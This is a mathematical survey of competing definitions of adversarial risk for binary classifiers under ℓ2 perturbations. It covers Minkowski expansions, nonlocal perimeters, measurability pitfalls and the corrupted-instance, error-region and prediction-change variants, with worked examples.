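# Definitions of adversarial risk for binary classifiers under ℓ2 perturbations

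## Classifiers, perturbations and the mathematics needed

Adversarial risk is a classifier's error rate when an adversary may shift each input by a small distance before the classifier labels it. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, traces the subject to Szegedy and colleagues' discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image cause errors in deep networks that otherwise classify images very well. A classifier can therefore have high adversarial risk even when its ordinary error rate is low.

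Researchers do not agree on how to define adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, list definitions based on set expansions, transport maps, Markov kernels and couplings, all for one of the simplest cases, two classes in Euclidean space with ℓ2-bounded perturbations. These definitions often give the same value, but when they differ, a theorem about one may be false for another.

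### Risk without an adversary

Each input is a point x in d-dimensional Euclidean space with a label of 0 or 1. Inputs with label 0 follow a probability distribution p₀, and those with label 1 follow p₁. Labels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio T:1, so label 0 has prior probability T/(T+1). Assuming T ≥ 1 loses no generality, since the labels can be swapped.

A classifier that gives each input one fixed label amounts to a set, its decision region A. Points in A get the label 1 and points in the complement Aᶜ get the label 0. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its mean is the standard risk:

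R(A) = T/(T+1) · p₀(A) + 1/(T+1) · p₁(Aᶜ).

If the two distributions have densities p₀ and p₁, a point x inside A contributes T·p₀(x) to the risk and a point outside contributes p₁(x), both up to the factor 1/(T+1). The risk is therefore smallest when A consists of the points where p₁(x) exceeds T·p₀(x). Points where the two are equal can be included or left out. This minimum is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach without an adversary.

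For equal priors (T = 1), the formula becomes R(A) = ½(1 − [p₁(A) − p₀(A)]), so minimising the risk means maximising p₁(A) − p₀(A). The maximum over all regions A is the total variation distance TV(p₀, p₁), so the Bayes risk is ½(1 − TV). *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) also treats total variation as a transport cost, the smallest share of probability that must move, regardless of distance, to turn one distribution into the other.

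A two-point example illustrates both forms. Let p₀ put 0.8 on the point 0 and 0.2 on the point 1, and let p₁ put 0.3 and 0.7 there. Turning p₀ into p₁ requires moving 0.5 of the mass, so TV = 0.5 and, with equal priors, the Bayes risk is 0.25. The region A = {1} attains this risk, since ½(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25. The total variation formula no longer applies with unequal priors. At T = 4, the best classifier always answers 0 and has risk 0.2, while A = {1} has risk 0.22.

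The Gaussian example, to which later calculations return, has p₀ = N(−1,1), p₁ = N(1,1), equal priors and A = [0,∞). Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. An input with label 0 lands in A when it exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation, which has probability Φ(−1). By symmetry an input with label 1 falls outside A with the same probability. The standard risk is therefore

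½Φ(−1) + ½Φ(−1) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159.

No other region does better, because the densities cross at 0 and p₁ is larger to the right. The total variation formula gives the same value, since TV = Φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.683 and (1 − 0.683)/2 ≈ 0.159.

### Small shifts and what they leave open

An ℓ2 perturbation of budget ε replaces x with some x′ satisfying ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between x and x′, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the coordinates. In the Gaussian example, ε = 0.5. The adversary can move an input at 0.3 anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8, and so can change its label. An input at 0.7 can move no lower than 0.2, so it can't reach the boundary.

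Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, give 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 as typical ℓ2 budgets for the CIFAR collections of small colour photographs. For the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the largest change in any single coordinate, they give 0.031. The two kinds of budget are not interchangeable, because changing each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 coordinates by 0.031 makes an ℓ2 shift of about 1.7, more than twice the largest of these ℓ2 budgets.

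The one-dimensional calculation can also apply in higher dimensions. Take two Gaussians in d dimensions with identity covariance and means a distance 2 apart, and let A be the half-space of points at least as near to the mean of p₁ as to the mean of p₀. Whether a point lies in A depends only on its coordinate along the line through the means. Measured from the midpoint, that coordinate follows N(−1,1) for label 0 and N(1,1) for label 1, so the standard risk is again 0.159. A shift of ℓ2 length ε changes the coordinate by at most ε, and by exactly ε when it runs along the line, so the adversary can increase the risk by the same amount as in one dimension. This depends on using the ℓ2 norm, because an ℓ∞ shift of size ε can change the coordinate by up to √d ε, depending on the direction of the line.

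Informally, adversarial risk is the error rate under the worst perturbation that the budget allows, but turning this idea into a number requires four decisions.

Definitions of adversarial risk can differ in how the adversary perturbs inputs. It might choose a single new position for each input, or choose at random among several positions. It might also replace the whole distribution p₀ with a nearby one, without specifying where each input moves.

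A definition of adversarial risk must also specify how the budget applies. A hard budget limits the shift of every input, or of every input outside a set of probability zero. An average budget limits only the average size of the shifts, so the adversary can shift some inputs less and others more.

Adversarial risk also depends on the choice of loss. The 0-1 loss counts errors, but it is flat almost everywhere, so it gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow. Practitioners therefore train with smoother losses, whose expected worst case is not an error rate. Even with the 0-1 loss, the risk depends on which label counts as correct after the perturbation. This is usually the label of the original input, which gives the corrupted-instance risk.

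The last decision is which regions, maps and loss functions to admit. Without restrictions on them, the risk may be undefined.

### Moving probability from place to place

The competing definitions use a few standard ways to describe how probability moves. Let μ be the distribution that puts probability ½ on each of the points 0 and 1.

A transport map is a measurable function f that sends each x to one point f(x). The push-forward of μ by f, written f♯μ, is the distribution of f(x) when x follows μ. For each set B, f♯μ(B) = μ(f⁻¹(B)), so the mass that arrives in B is the mass of the points that f sends there. For example, if μ has mass ½ at 0 and ½ at 1, and f(0) = 0.5 and f(1) = 1, then f♯μ has mass ½ at 0.5 and ½ at 1. A map can merge the two masses by sending both points to 0.5, but it can't split the mass at a point x, because all of it goes to f(x).

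A Markov kernel κ removes that restriction. It assigns to each x a probability distribution κ(x,·) over destinations, and κ(x,B) must be a measurable function of x for each Borel set B. For example, suppose κ sends 0 to −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability and keeps 1 fixed. The resulting distribution has mass ¼ at −0.5, ¼ at 0.5 and ½ at 1, and no map can produce it from μ. Every map f is also a kernel, with κ(x,·) placing all its mass at f(x).

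A coupling of two distributions μ and ν is a joint distribution of pairs (x, x′) in which x follows μ and x′ follows ν. It describes how mass moves from μ to ν. Suppose μ puts ½ on 0 and ½ on 1, while ν puts ½ on 0.5 and ½ on 1.5. One coupling pairs 0 with 0.5 and 1 with 1.5, so all the mass moves 0.5. Another pairs 0 with 1.5 and 1 with 0.5, so half the mass moves 1.5 and the other half moves 0.5. Drawing x and x′ independently also gives a coupling, with a mean distance of 0.75.

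Wasserstein distances pick out the cheapest coupling. For p ≥ 1,

Wₚ(μ, ν) = (inf over couplings of E‖x − x′‖₂ᵖ)^(1/p),

where E is the mean under the coupling. (The definition in Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, has p as the outer exponent. This is a misprint, since their own worked example uses 1/p.) As p grows, long moves weigh more and more, and in the limit only the longest one counts. That limit is W∞, the smallest δ for which some coupling moves almost no mass further than δ. In the example just given, the straight coupling is the cheapest for every p, and all the distances equal 0.5.

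The Wasserstein distances differ when a small amount of mass has to move far. Suppose μ is as before and ν puts mass 0.4 on the point 0 and 0.6 on the point 1. A mass of 0.1 then has to move a distance of 1, so W₁ = 0.1 and W₂ = √0.1 ≈ 0.316, but W∞ = 1. An adversary limited to a W₁ or W₂ distance of 0.5 can make this change, but one limited to a W∞ distance of 0.5 can't. In general, Wₚ ≤ W_q ≤ W∞ for p ≤ q, and the distances can still differ for smooth distributions. In an example from Pydi and Jog (2019), moving a uniform distribution on [0,1] to the single point 0 gives W₁ = ½ and W∞ = 1.

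W∞ often appears in the study of hard budgets because W∞(μ, ν) ≤ ε holds exactly when some coupling of μ and ν moves points by at most ε almost surely.

### Why a probability may be undefined

A probability distribution on Euclidean space gives a probability to every Borel set, but not to every set of points. A Borel set is any set that one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Intervals, balls, half-spaces and any region a person could draw are Borel sets.

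The set of inputs that an adversary can move into a Borel set A may not itself be Borel. It consists of the first coordinates of the pairs (x, x′) in which x′ lies in A and within ε of x. These pairs form a Borel set, so the set of inputs is a projection of a Borel set. Such projections are analytic sets (in general, an analytic set is the image of a Borel set under a continuous function), and an analytic set need not be Borel. The formula for adversarial risk may then include the probability of a set for which no probability is defined.

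A set S that is not Borel can still be given a probability under a distribution μ if there are Borel sets B₁ and B₂ such that B₁ ⊆ S ⊆ B₂ and μ(B₁) = μ(B₂). The only consistent value for μ(S) is then the probability that B₁ and B₂ share. A set is universally measurable if such a pair exists for every probability distribution μ, though the pair may depend on μ. All analytic sets are universally measurable, including projections of Borel sets, so these projections have well-defined probabilities once p₀ and p₁ are extended to the universally measurable sets.

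Lebesgue measurability is a weaker condition, requiring only a pair B₁ and B₂ whose difference has zero volume. This is enough if p₀ and p₁ have densities, because a set of zero volume then has zero probability, but it is not enough in general. For example, let p₀ be the uniform distribution on a line segment in the plane. Every subset of the segment has zero area and is therefore Lebesgue measurable, including subsets whose probability under p₀ is undefined.

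The same difficulty arises for functions. The worst loss within distance ε of x is a supremum over uncountably many points x′, so it may not be Borel measurable even when the loss is.

### How the definitions multiplied

Applied work settled early on one formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed to choose the parameters θ of a network so as to minimise

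ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the label, L the loss and S the set of allowed perturbations. They trace formulas of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The formula describes adversarial training directly: find a damaging δ for each training example, then adjust θ to reduce the loss there. In their experiments S was an ℓ∞ ball, and gradient steps stood in for the exact maximum. Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR10 network kept 46%. A search of that kind can miss the worst δ, so these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

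Nothing more was needed for training, but theorists wanted to prove results about the best possible classifier or the adversary's best strategy, and each group wrote the definition its proof required. Bhagoji and colleagues wanted lower bounds that hold for every classifier, and a neighbourhood N(x) of permitted points around each input was enough for that. Pydi and Jog objected in 2019 that the worst-case loss may not be measurable, and that two earlier proofs had assumed a measurable map that attains the supremum, although such a map need not exist in general. They used Markov kernels instead, which also let the adversary randomise.

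Pinot and his co-authors treated attack and defence as a game. They represented the adversary's strategy as a pair of transport maps, one for each label, because they needed a strategy they could write down and compare with others. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) also studied a game, but allowed both players to randomise. Its duality argument required the adversary's options to form a convex and compact set, and the distributions that an adversary can reach through couplings form such a set.

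| Work | Adversary | Budget | Classifiers and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | One perturbation per example, from a set S | Hard; ℓ∞ in the experiments | Neural networks; a training loss such as cross-entropy |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Any point of a neighbourhood N(x) | Hard, for every input | Any measurable classifier; 0-1 loss |
| Pydi and Jog, 2019 | One Markov kernel per label | Hard, for almost every input | General loss; closed regions A for the 0-1 results |
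| Pinot and colleagues | One transport map per label | Hard, for almost every input; ℓ2 | Signs of continuous functions; 0-1 loss |
| Meunier and colleagues | A coupling of labelled examples that keeps the label | Hard, for almost every example | Random mixtures of classifiers; bounded, upper semicontinuous loss |

In the last row, "upper semicontinuous" means that the loss at a point is never lower than the limit of the losses along any sequence approaching it. Like the restriction to closed regions or to signs of continuous functions, this condition excludes the non-measurable cases. These restrictions make the results less general, since a theorem about closed regions does not cover arbitrary Borel regions. Pydi and Jog took up the general case in their 2022 comparison, where they complain that neglect of measurability had already led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

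## Risk by expanding the decision region

The most direct definition of adversarial risk expands each decision region by the budget ε and measures the probability mass of the opposite class that falls inside. An input counts as an error if any point within ℓ2 distance ε of it is misclassified, so there is no need to describe how the adversary chooses a perturbation.

### From a supremum to a set

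Take the expected worst-case loss with the 0-1 loss, and keep the original label as the correct one after the move. (Error-region risk, which the next section covers, uses the correct label at the new position instead.) An input x with label 0 has worst-case loss 1 if some point x′ of A satisfies ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise. Distance is symmetric, so such an x′ exists exactly when x lies in the closed ε-ball around some point of A, that is, when x belongs to the Minkowski expansion A⊕ε. Therefore

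sup over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε of 1{x′ ∈ A} = 1{x ∈ A⊕ε},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The mean of the right-hand side under p₀ is p₀(A⊕ε). For an input with label 1 the harmful positions are those in Aᶜ, and the same argument gives p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε). Weighting the two terms by the priors gives

R_ε(A) = [T·p₀(A⊕ε) + p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε)] / (T+1).

Pydi and Jog reach the same formula, although one step of their proof fails. They take a sequence of points of A within ε of x and assert that it has a limit in A, which need not be true unless A is closed. The step is unnecessary because an indicator takes only the values 0 and 1, so its supremum can equal 1 only if the indicator equals 1 at some x′.

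In the Gaussian example, A = [0,∞) and ε = 0.5, so A⊕ε = [−0.5,∞) and (Aᶜ)⊕ε = (−∞,0.5). An input with label 0 has mean −1 and lands in [−0.5,∞) with probability Φ(−0.5). By symmetry an input with label 1 lands in (−∞,0.5) with the same probability, and the adversarial risk is

½Φ(−0.5) + ½Φ(−0.5) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.309.

The two expanded sets overlap between −0.5 and 0.5. An input in that band counts as an error whichever label it has.

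### Standard risk plus a boundary term

An input that the classifier already gets wrong stays wrong, since the adversary can leave it where it is. The additional errors come from inputs on the correct side of the boundary that lie too close to it. In the Gaussian example these are the label-0 inputs between −0.5 and 0 and the label-1 inputs between 0 and 0.5. Each class puts probability Φ(1) − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.150 on its own strip, so the adversarial risk splits into

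0.309 ≈ 0.159 + 0.150,

the standard risk plus a boundary term.

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, turn this split into a general identity. Their adversary can move x to any x′ at a distance strictly less than ε. With w₀ = T/(T+1) and w₁ = 1/(T+1) for the class probabilities, they show that for every Borel region A

adversarial risk = standard risk + ε·Per_ε(A),

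where

Per_ε(A) = (1/ε)·[ w₀p₀(points outside A at distance less than ε from A) + w₁p₁(points inside A at distance less than ε from Aᶜ) ].

The expansion of A contains A, so subtracting p₀(A) from the probability of the expansion leaves the probability of the outer strip. The same argument applied to Aᶜ gives the probability of the inner strip. This proves the identity, which is exact for every positive ε.

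Bungert et al. call Per_ε a nonlocal perimeter. The mass of a thin strip divided by its width is roughly the size of the boundary, weighted by the data density there. The perimeter is nonlocal because it depends on points up to ε away from the boundary. In the Gaussian example, it is 0.150/0.5 ≈ 0.300 at ε = 0.5. It falls to 0.254 at ε = 0.1 and 0.243 at ε = 0.01, and it approaches 0.242, the density of either class at 0. A small budget ε therefore adds about 0.242ε to the risk.

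*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) studies this limit in general. As ε shrinks, the nonlocal perimeter converges to a local perimeter weighted by the class densities along the boundary. The limit also depends on the boundary's direction where both densities jump, but not if at least one density is continuous. The paper proves, under an extra condition, that the best regions for small budgets approach a Bayes-optimal region of least perimeter. Minimizing the perimeter therefore determines how to classify points where T·p₀(x) = p₁(x), which the standard risk leaves open.

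Unlike an ordinary perimeter, the nonlocal perimeter Per_ε can differ between a set and its complement, because it weights the outer strip by p₀ and the inner strip by p₁. If the Gaussian classifier's two labels were swapped, each class would have only Φ(1.5) − Φ(1) ≈ 0.092 of its mass in the relevant strip, and the perimeter would drop from 0.300 to 0.184. The swapped classifier would still be far worse, because its standard risk is 0.841.

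Per_ε does share with ordinary perimeters the property of submodularity:

Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B).

For instance, if two intervals have a narrow gap between them, a label-0 input in the gap and within reach of both counts twice in the sum of their perimeters but only once in the perimeter of their union. Bungert and colleagues use submodularity to replace the search over regions with a convex problem over functions with values between 0 and 1. The level sets of a solution are optimal regions.

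Under the identity, adversarial training resembles ordinary regularisation, which minimises an error plus a penalty on complicated boundaries. But here changing the penalty's weight also changes the penalty itself, because ε is both the weight and the width of the strip.

### Three ways to expand a set

The formula for R_ε(A) uses closed balls around the points of A, and Bungert and his co-authors use open balls. A third version ignores balls and asks only how far x is from A, where dist(x,A) is the infimum of ‖x − a‖₂ over all a in A. The three expansions are:

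- the open expansion, all x with dist(x,A) < ε;
- the Minkowski expansion A⊕ε, all x for which some a in A satisfies ‖x − a‖₂ ≤ ε;
- the closed expansion, all x with dist(x,A) ≤ ε.

The open expansion is the union of the open ε-balls around points of A. It lies inside the Minkowski expansion, which lies inside the closed one. All three can differ. In Pydi and Jog's example, A = (0,1], the open expansion is (−ε,1+ε), the Minkowski expansion is (−ε,1+ε], and the closed expansion is [−ε,1+ε].

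If A is closed, its Minkowski and closed expansions coincide, because every x has a nearest point in A. If A is open and ε > 0, its Minkowski and open expansions coincide, because A contains a small ball around any point a of A at distance exactly ε from x, and part of that ball is closer to x than a is. The complement of a closed region is open, so the Minkowski risk of a closed region A combines the closed expansion of A with the open expansion of Aᶜ.

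An example with point masses shows the differences. Every input with label 0 is at 0 and every input with label 1 is at 3, with equal priors and ε = 0.5. The threshold is at 0.5, exactly ε from the label-0 inputs. The label-1 inputs are 2.5 from the threshold, too far for an allowed perturbation to reach it, so only the label-0 inputs matter.

| Region A | Standard risk | Open | Minkowski | Closed |
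|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5,∞) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| [0.5,∞) | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

With A = (0.5,∞), the adversary can move an input from 0 to 0.5, but 0.5 is still outside A. No allowed move causes an error, so the Minkowski risk is 0. The closed expansion is [0,∞), which contains 0, so the closed risk is ½. With A = [0.5,∞), the same move causes an error, so the Minkowski risk is ½. The open expansion is (0,∞), which does not contain 0, so it gives a risk of 0.

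The closed expansion can therefore count an input as an error even if every point of A is further away than the budget ε, as long as some points are arbitrarily close to that distance. Pydi and Jog illustrate this with A = (0,1). (They print its closed expansion as [−ε,ε], a misprint for [−ε,1+ε].) The point −ε belongs to the closed expansion, but its distance from any δ in A is ε + δ, which can be arbitrarily close to ε but is always greater.

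A point lies in the open expansion exactly when it lies in A⊕δ for some δ < ε, and in the closed expansion exactly when it lies in A⊕δ for every δ > ε. For a Borel region A and ε > 0, the open risk is therefore the limit of the Minkowski risk as the budget rises to ε, and the closed risk is the limit as the budget falls to ε. The three risks differ only at budgets where the Minkowski risk jumps. Since the Minkowski risk never decreases as the budget grows, it has at most countably many jumps, so for any fixed Borel region and fixed distributions the three risks are equal at all but countably many budgets.

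Choosing a better region does not always remove the disagreement. If the label-1 inputs move from 3 to 1, the two classes are exactly 2ε apart, and inputs from both can reach the point 0.5. One class is misclassified at this point whether or not A contains it, so the Minkowski risk is at least ½ for every region A. The open risk of [0.5,∞) is still 0. Pydi and Jog remark that zero adversarial risk requires the supports of the two classes to be at least 2ε apart. This example shows that, under their Minkowski definition, a separation of exactly 2ε may not be enough.

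The three definitions also differ at ε = 0. A closed ball of radius 0 is a single point, so A⊕0 = A and the Minkowski risk equals the standard risk. No point is at a distance less than 0 from A, so the open expansion is empty and the open risk is 0 for every classifier, including the Gaussian one whose standard risk is 0.159. The closed expansion is the closure of A, which includes all of A's boundary points. With label-0 inputs at 0, label-1 inputs at 3 and A = (0,∞), the standard risk is 0, but the closed risk is ½ because the closure contains 0. Pydi considers it a drawback of both the open and closed versions that they do not recover the standard risk.

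### Ignoring sets of measure zero

Adding a single point to A leaves the standard risk unchanged if the data have densities, but it can raise the adversarial risk. In the Gaussian example, replace A = [0,∞) by [0,∞) ∪ {−2}. The standard risk is still 0.159, but the adversary can now move any label-0 input between −2.5 and −1.5 to −2, which raises the adversarial risk from 0.309 to 0.429. If A instead consists of [0,∞) and every negative rational number, the adversary can move every label-0 input to a point classified as 1, and the adversarial risk is ½ + ½Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.654.

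Such additions do not affect Bungert and colleagues' essential-supremum variant. It fixes a reference measure ν and counts an input as an error only if the harmful part of its open ε-ball has positive ν-measure. If ν is ordinary length on the line, both altered classifiers again have a risk of 0.309.

The risk depends heavily on ν. Setting ν to the data distribution, a seemingly natural choice, can make the adversary powerless. In an example from Bungert et al., half of the data lies at −1 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1, and 1 < ε < 2. The open balls of radius ε around the two points overlap, so with the ordinary supremum every region has a risk of at least ½. If ν is the data distribution, only the two data points have positive measure, and neither lies within ε of the other, so any half-line starting strictly between −1 and 1 has risk 0.

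The measure ν must therefore satisfy three conditions. Any set with ν-measure zero must have probability zero under the data distribution, and the support of ν must contain every point within ε of the data. ν must also be locally doubling, meaning that at almost every point, the ratio of the measure of the ball of radius 2r to that of the ball of radius r stays bounded as r shrinks. If the data have a density or consist of finitely many points, the sum of the data distribution and a Gaussian with full support satisfies all three conditions.

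With such a ν, every region A has a version A* that differs from it only by a ν-null set and for which the ordinary and essential worst cases agree at every point of the data's support. A* contains the whole open ε-ball around such a point if almost all of the ball lies in A, and none of the ball if almost none of it lies in A. These conditions never conflict, because the overlap of two such balls, if there is one, contains a small ball of positive measure, which cannot lie both almost entirely inside A and almost entirely outside it.

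This argument fails for closed balls. The closed balls of radius 0.5 around 0 and 1 share only the point 0.5, which may have measure zero, and the construction could assign it to both sides. The same point made the open and Minkowski risks differ when the classes were exactly 2ε apart. For open balls, the construction shows that the ordinary and essential definitions give the same lowest risk over all regions, although they can differ by a lot for a particular A.

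### A Borel region with a non-Borel expansion

For any set A, the open expansion is open and the closed expansion is closed, so both are Borel and have probabilities under p₀ and p₁. The Minkowski expansion contains exactly the points that a perturbation within the budget can move into A, but it need not be Borel.

Pydi and Jog prove that it can fail by bending a flat set around an axis:

1. Take a Borel set S in the square [−ε,ε]² whose projection S₁ onto the first axis is not Borel. Such sets exist by a classical theorem.
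2. Send each point (x₁,x₂) of S to (x₁, x₂, √(ε² − x₂²)) in three-dimensional space. The image A lies on half of a cylinder of radius ε around the first axis.
3. The map is continuous on the square, and dropping the third coordinate reverses it, so A is Borel. (Pydi and Jog describe the map as a homeomorphism of the whole space. It is not, but the square is all that the proof needs.)
4. The squared distance from an axis point (t,0,0) to a point of A with first coordinate x₁ is (t − x₁)² + ε². This is at most ε² only if t = x₁.
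5. The axis point (t,0,0) therefore belongs to A⊕ε exactly when t belongs to S₁. If A⊕ε were Borel, its intersection with the axis would be Borel too, and so would S₁, which is a contradiction.

Padding A with zeros gives an example in every higher dimension. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) credits Pydi and Jog with examples in every dimension above one, but for the ℓ2 norm no example exists in the plane. The Minkowski expansion consists of the open expansion and the points at distance exactly ε from A that have a nearest point in A itself. In the plane, all but countably many points have at most two nearest points in the closure of A. The set of added points is therefore Borel, because the projection of a Borel set is Borel if only countably many of its points lie above each point of the projection.

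The risk is still defined despite the failure in three dimensions, because the expansion of a Borel region is analytic and therefore universally measurable. Pydi and Jog give the expansion a probability by extending p₀ and p₁ to the universally measurable sets. *Existence and Minimax Theorems* takes the same approach and integrates against the completed measure.

In three dimensions, the expansion of a universally measurable set need not be universally measurable, although that paper and *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) state that it always is. If their claim held, one could expand a region repeatedly without leaving the class. The half-cylinder gives a counterexample. The square contains universally measurable sets whose projections are not universally measurable. (One kind is the graph of a one-to-one function from a non-measurable set into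 a set that has probability zero under every distribution without point masses.) Placing such a set on the half-cylinder gives a universally measurable A whose expansion meets the axis in that projection, so the expansion is not universally measurable. The counterexample does not affect Borel sets, whose expansions are analytic.

### Why densities remove the differences

The closed expansion differs from the open one by the set E of points at distance exactly ε from A. Pydi and Jog show that E has volume zero when ε is positive, because every small ball centered at a point of E contains a smaller ball, of proportional radius, that doesn't intersect E.

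Take a point e of E and a radius r ≤ ε. Some a in A satisfies ‖e − a‖₂ < ε + r/4. Walk from e towards a for a distance r/2 and call the new position z. Every point y within r/4 of z satisfies

‖y − a‖₂ ≤ r/4 + ‖e − a‖₂ − r/2 < ε,

so y lies in the open expansion and not in E. The ball of radius r around e therefore contains a ball of radius r/4 that misses E entirely. Sets with holes of this kind, of a size proportional to r, are called porous.

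In d dimensions, the hole takes up a fraction (1/4)ᵈ of the larger ball, and this fraction does not depend on r. By Lebesgue's density theorem, if E had positive volume, the fraction of the ball that E fills would approach 1 as the ball shrinks around almost every point of E. But E fills at most 1 − (1/4)ᵈ of each such ball, so its volume is zero.

If p₀ and p₁ have densities, E has probability zero under both. The Minkowski expansion lies between the open and closed ones, so all three have the same probability under p₀. The same holds for the expansions of Aᶜ under p₁, so the three risks are equal. The Gaussian example therefore gives 0.309 under every version. The argument does not require A to be measurable, so when the data have densities, even a region with no well-defined standard risk has a well-defined adversarial risk at every positive budget.

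The argument needs ε > 0 because it only considers radii r ≤ ε. Pydi and Jog state their theorem for ε ≥ 0, but the claimed equality with the closed risk is false at ε = 0. For the Gaussian classifier that also labels negative rationals 1, the Minkowski risk at ε = 0 is the standard risk, 0.159. The closure of A is the whole line, so the closed risk is ½ + ½Φ(−1) ≈ 0.579.

### The claim about Lebesgue measurable regions

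Pydi and Jog also claim that R_ε(A) is well defined for every Lebesgue measurable region A in ℝᵈ, without requiring p₀ and p₁ to have densities. Their proof shows only that A⊕ε is Lebesgue measurable, which is not enough without densities.

The previous section's example of a line segment in the plane can be extended to show that p₀(A⊕ε) may be undefined even when A is Lebesgue measurable. Let p₀ be uniform on the vertical segment {0}×[0,1]. Let N be a subset of [0,1] that is not Lebesgue measurable, and let A = {ε}×N for some ε > 0. The region A lies on a vertical line, so it has area zero and is Lebesgue measurable. A point (0,s) of the segment is at distance √(ε² + (s − t)²) from the point (ε,t) of A, which is at most ε only if s = t. Hence A⊕ε intersects the segment exactly in {0}×N, so p₀(A⊕ε) would have to equal the length of N, which is undefined.

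The other two expansions, open and closed, still have well-defined probabilities under p₀, but these can differ by as much as 1. Every point of the segment is at least ε from A, so the open expansion has probability 0. If N is dense in [0,1], every point of the segment is at distance exactly ε from A, so the closed expansion has probability 1.

The mistake probably comes from the 2021 conference version, where Pydi and Jog's notation equates the Lebesgue measurable sets of ℝᵈ with the universally measurable ones. If that were true, any distribution extended to the universally measurable sets would assign a probability to A⊕ε. But the set {0}×N is Lebesgue measurable in the plane and not universally measurable. The 2022 version omits the equation but keeps the theorem, and Pydi repeats the claim in his dissertation. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, Pydi and Jog say that they "fix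 measure theoretic issues" but don't mention Lebesgue measurable regions, so the abstract doesn't show whether they corrected the theorem.

The claim becomes true if p₀ and p₁ have densities, or if A is Borel, in which case the distributions can be arbitrary. Data sets with finitely many points need neither assumption, because a distribution made of point masses extends to every subset of ℝᵈ. The table summarizes the results for ε > 0.

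| Distributions p₀ and p₁ | Region A | Is the Minkowski risk defined? | Do the three risks agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With densities | Any set | Yes | Yes |
| Finitely many point masses | Any set | Yes | Not always |
| Arbitrary | Borel | Yes, after completion | Not always |
| Arbitrary | Lebesgue measurable | Not always | Not always |

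## Which label counts as correct after the perturbation

The expansion formula compares the classifier's output at the perturbed input x′ with the label of the original input x. This is questionable when the perturbation changes the true label. For example, a few strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and the formula then counts an output of 8 as an error. Other definitions compare the output at x′ with the true label at x′, or with the classifier's output at x.

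Suppose that a true labelling function c gives the correct label, 0 or 1, at every point. Let h be the classifier, A the region where h = 1 and C the region where c = 1. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare h(x′) with. An input x counts as an error if some x′ within distance ε satisfies

- h(x′) ≠ c(x), for the corrupted-instance risk (CI);
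- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), for the error-region risk (ER);
- h(x′) ≠ h(x), for the prediction-change risk (PC).

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance form "constant-in-the-ball", because zero risk requires h to be constant on the ball around almost every input. It calls the error-region form "exact-in-the-ball", because zero risk under that definition requires h to equal c throughout the ball.

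### One classifier, three risks

Let x be uniform on [−1,1], with true label c(x) = 1{x ≥ 0}, classifier h(x) = 1{x ≥ 0.3} and perturbation radius ε = 0.2. The classifier is wrong on [0,0.3), so its standard risk is 0.15.

For the corrupted-instance risk, inputs with label 0 are safe because they lie below 0 and cannot reach 0.3. An input with label 1 fails if the adversary can move it below 0.3, which is possible from anywhere in [0,0.5), so the risk is 0.25. For the error-region risk, the adversary must move the input into [0,0.3), where h is wrong. This is possible from anywhere in [−0.2,0.5), so the risk is 0.35. For the prediction-change risk, the adversary must move the input across 0.3, which is possible from anywhere in [0.1,0.5), so the risk is 0.20.

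Each risk is the probability of a set built from Minkowski expansions. In the table, A △ C is the set where h and c differ.

| Risk | Inputs that count as errors | h = 1{x ≥ 0.3} | h = c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | (Cᶜ ∩ A⊕ε) ∪ (C ∩ (Aᶜ)⊕ε) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Error-region | (A △ C)⊕ε | 0.35 | 0 |
| Prediction-change | A⊕ε ∩ (Aᶜ)⊕ε | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If A and C are Borel, all three sets have well-defined probabilities after completion, as in the previous section. The definitions disagree mainly about perfect classifiers, as the last column shows. A perfect classifier has an error-region risk of 0 because it has no error set to expand, but every input near the true boundary still counts toward its risk under the other two definitions.

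### Inequalities and conditions for agreement

Write R for the standard risk and β for the probability that the true label changes somewhere within ε of x. In the example β = 0.20. The following always hold:

- max(R, PC) ≤ CI ≤ R + PC;
- R ≤ ER;
- |CI − ER| ≤ β;
- β ≤ ER + PC.

If h(x) ≠ c(x), the adversary can satisfy both the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions by leaving x unchanged. If h(x) = c(x), the corrupted-instance and prediction-change conditions are identical. The corrupted-instance set is therefore the union of the misclassified inputs and the prediction-change set, which gives the first line. In the example, this union is [0,0.3) ∪ [0.1,0.5) = [0,0.5).

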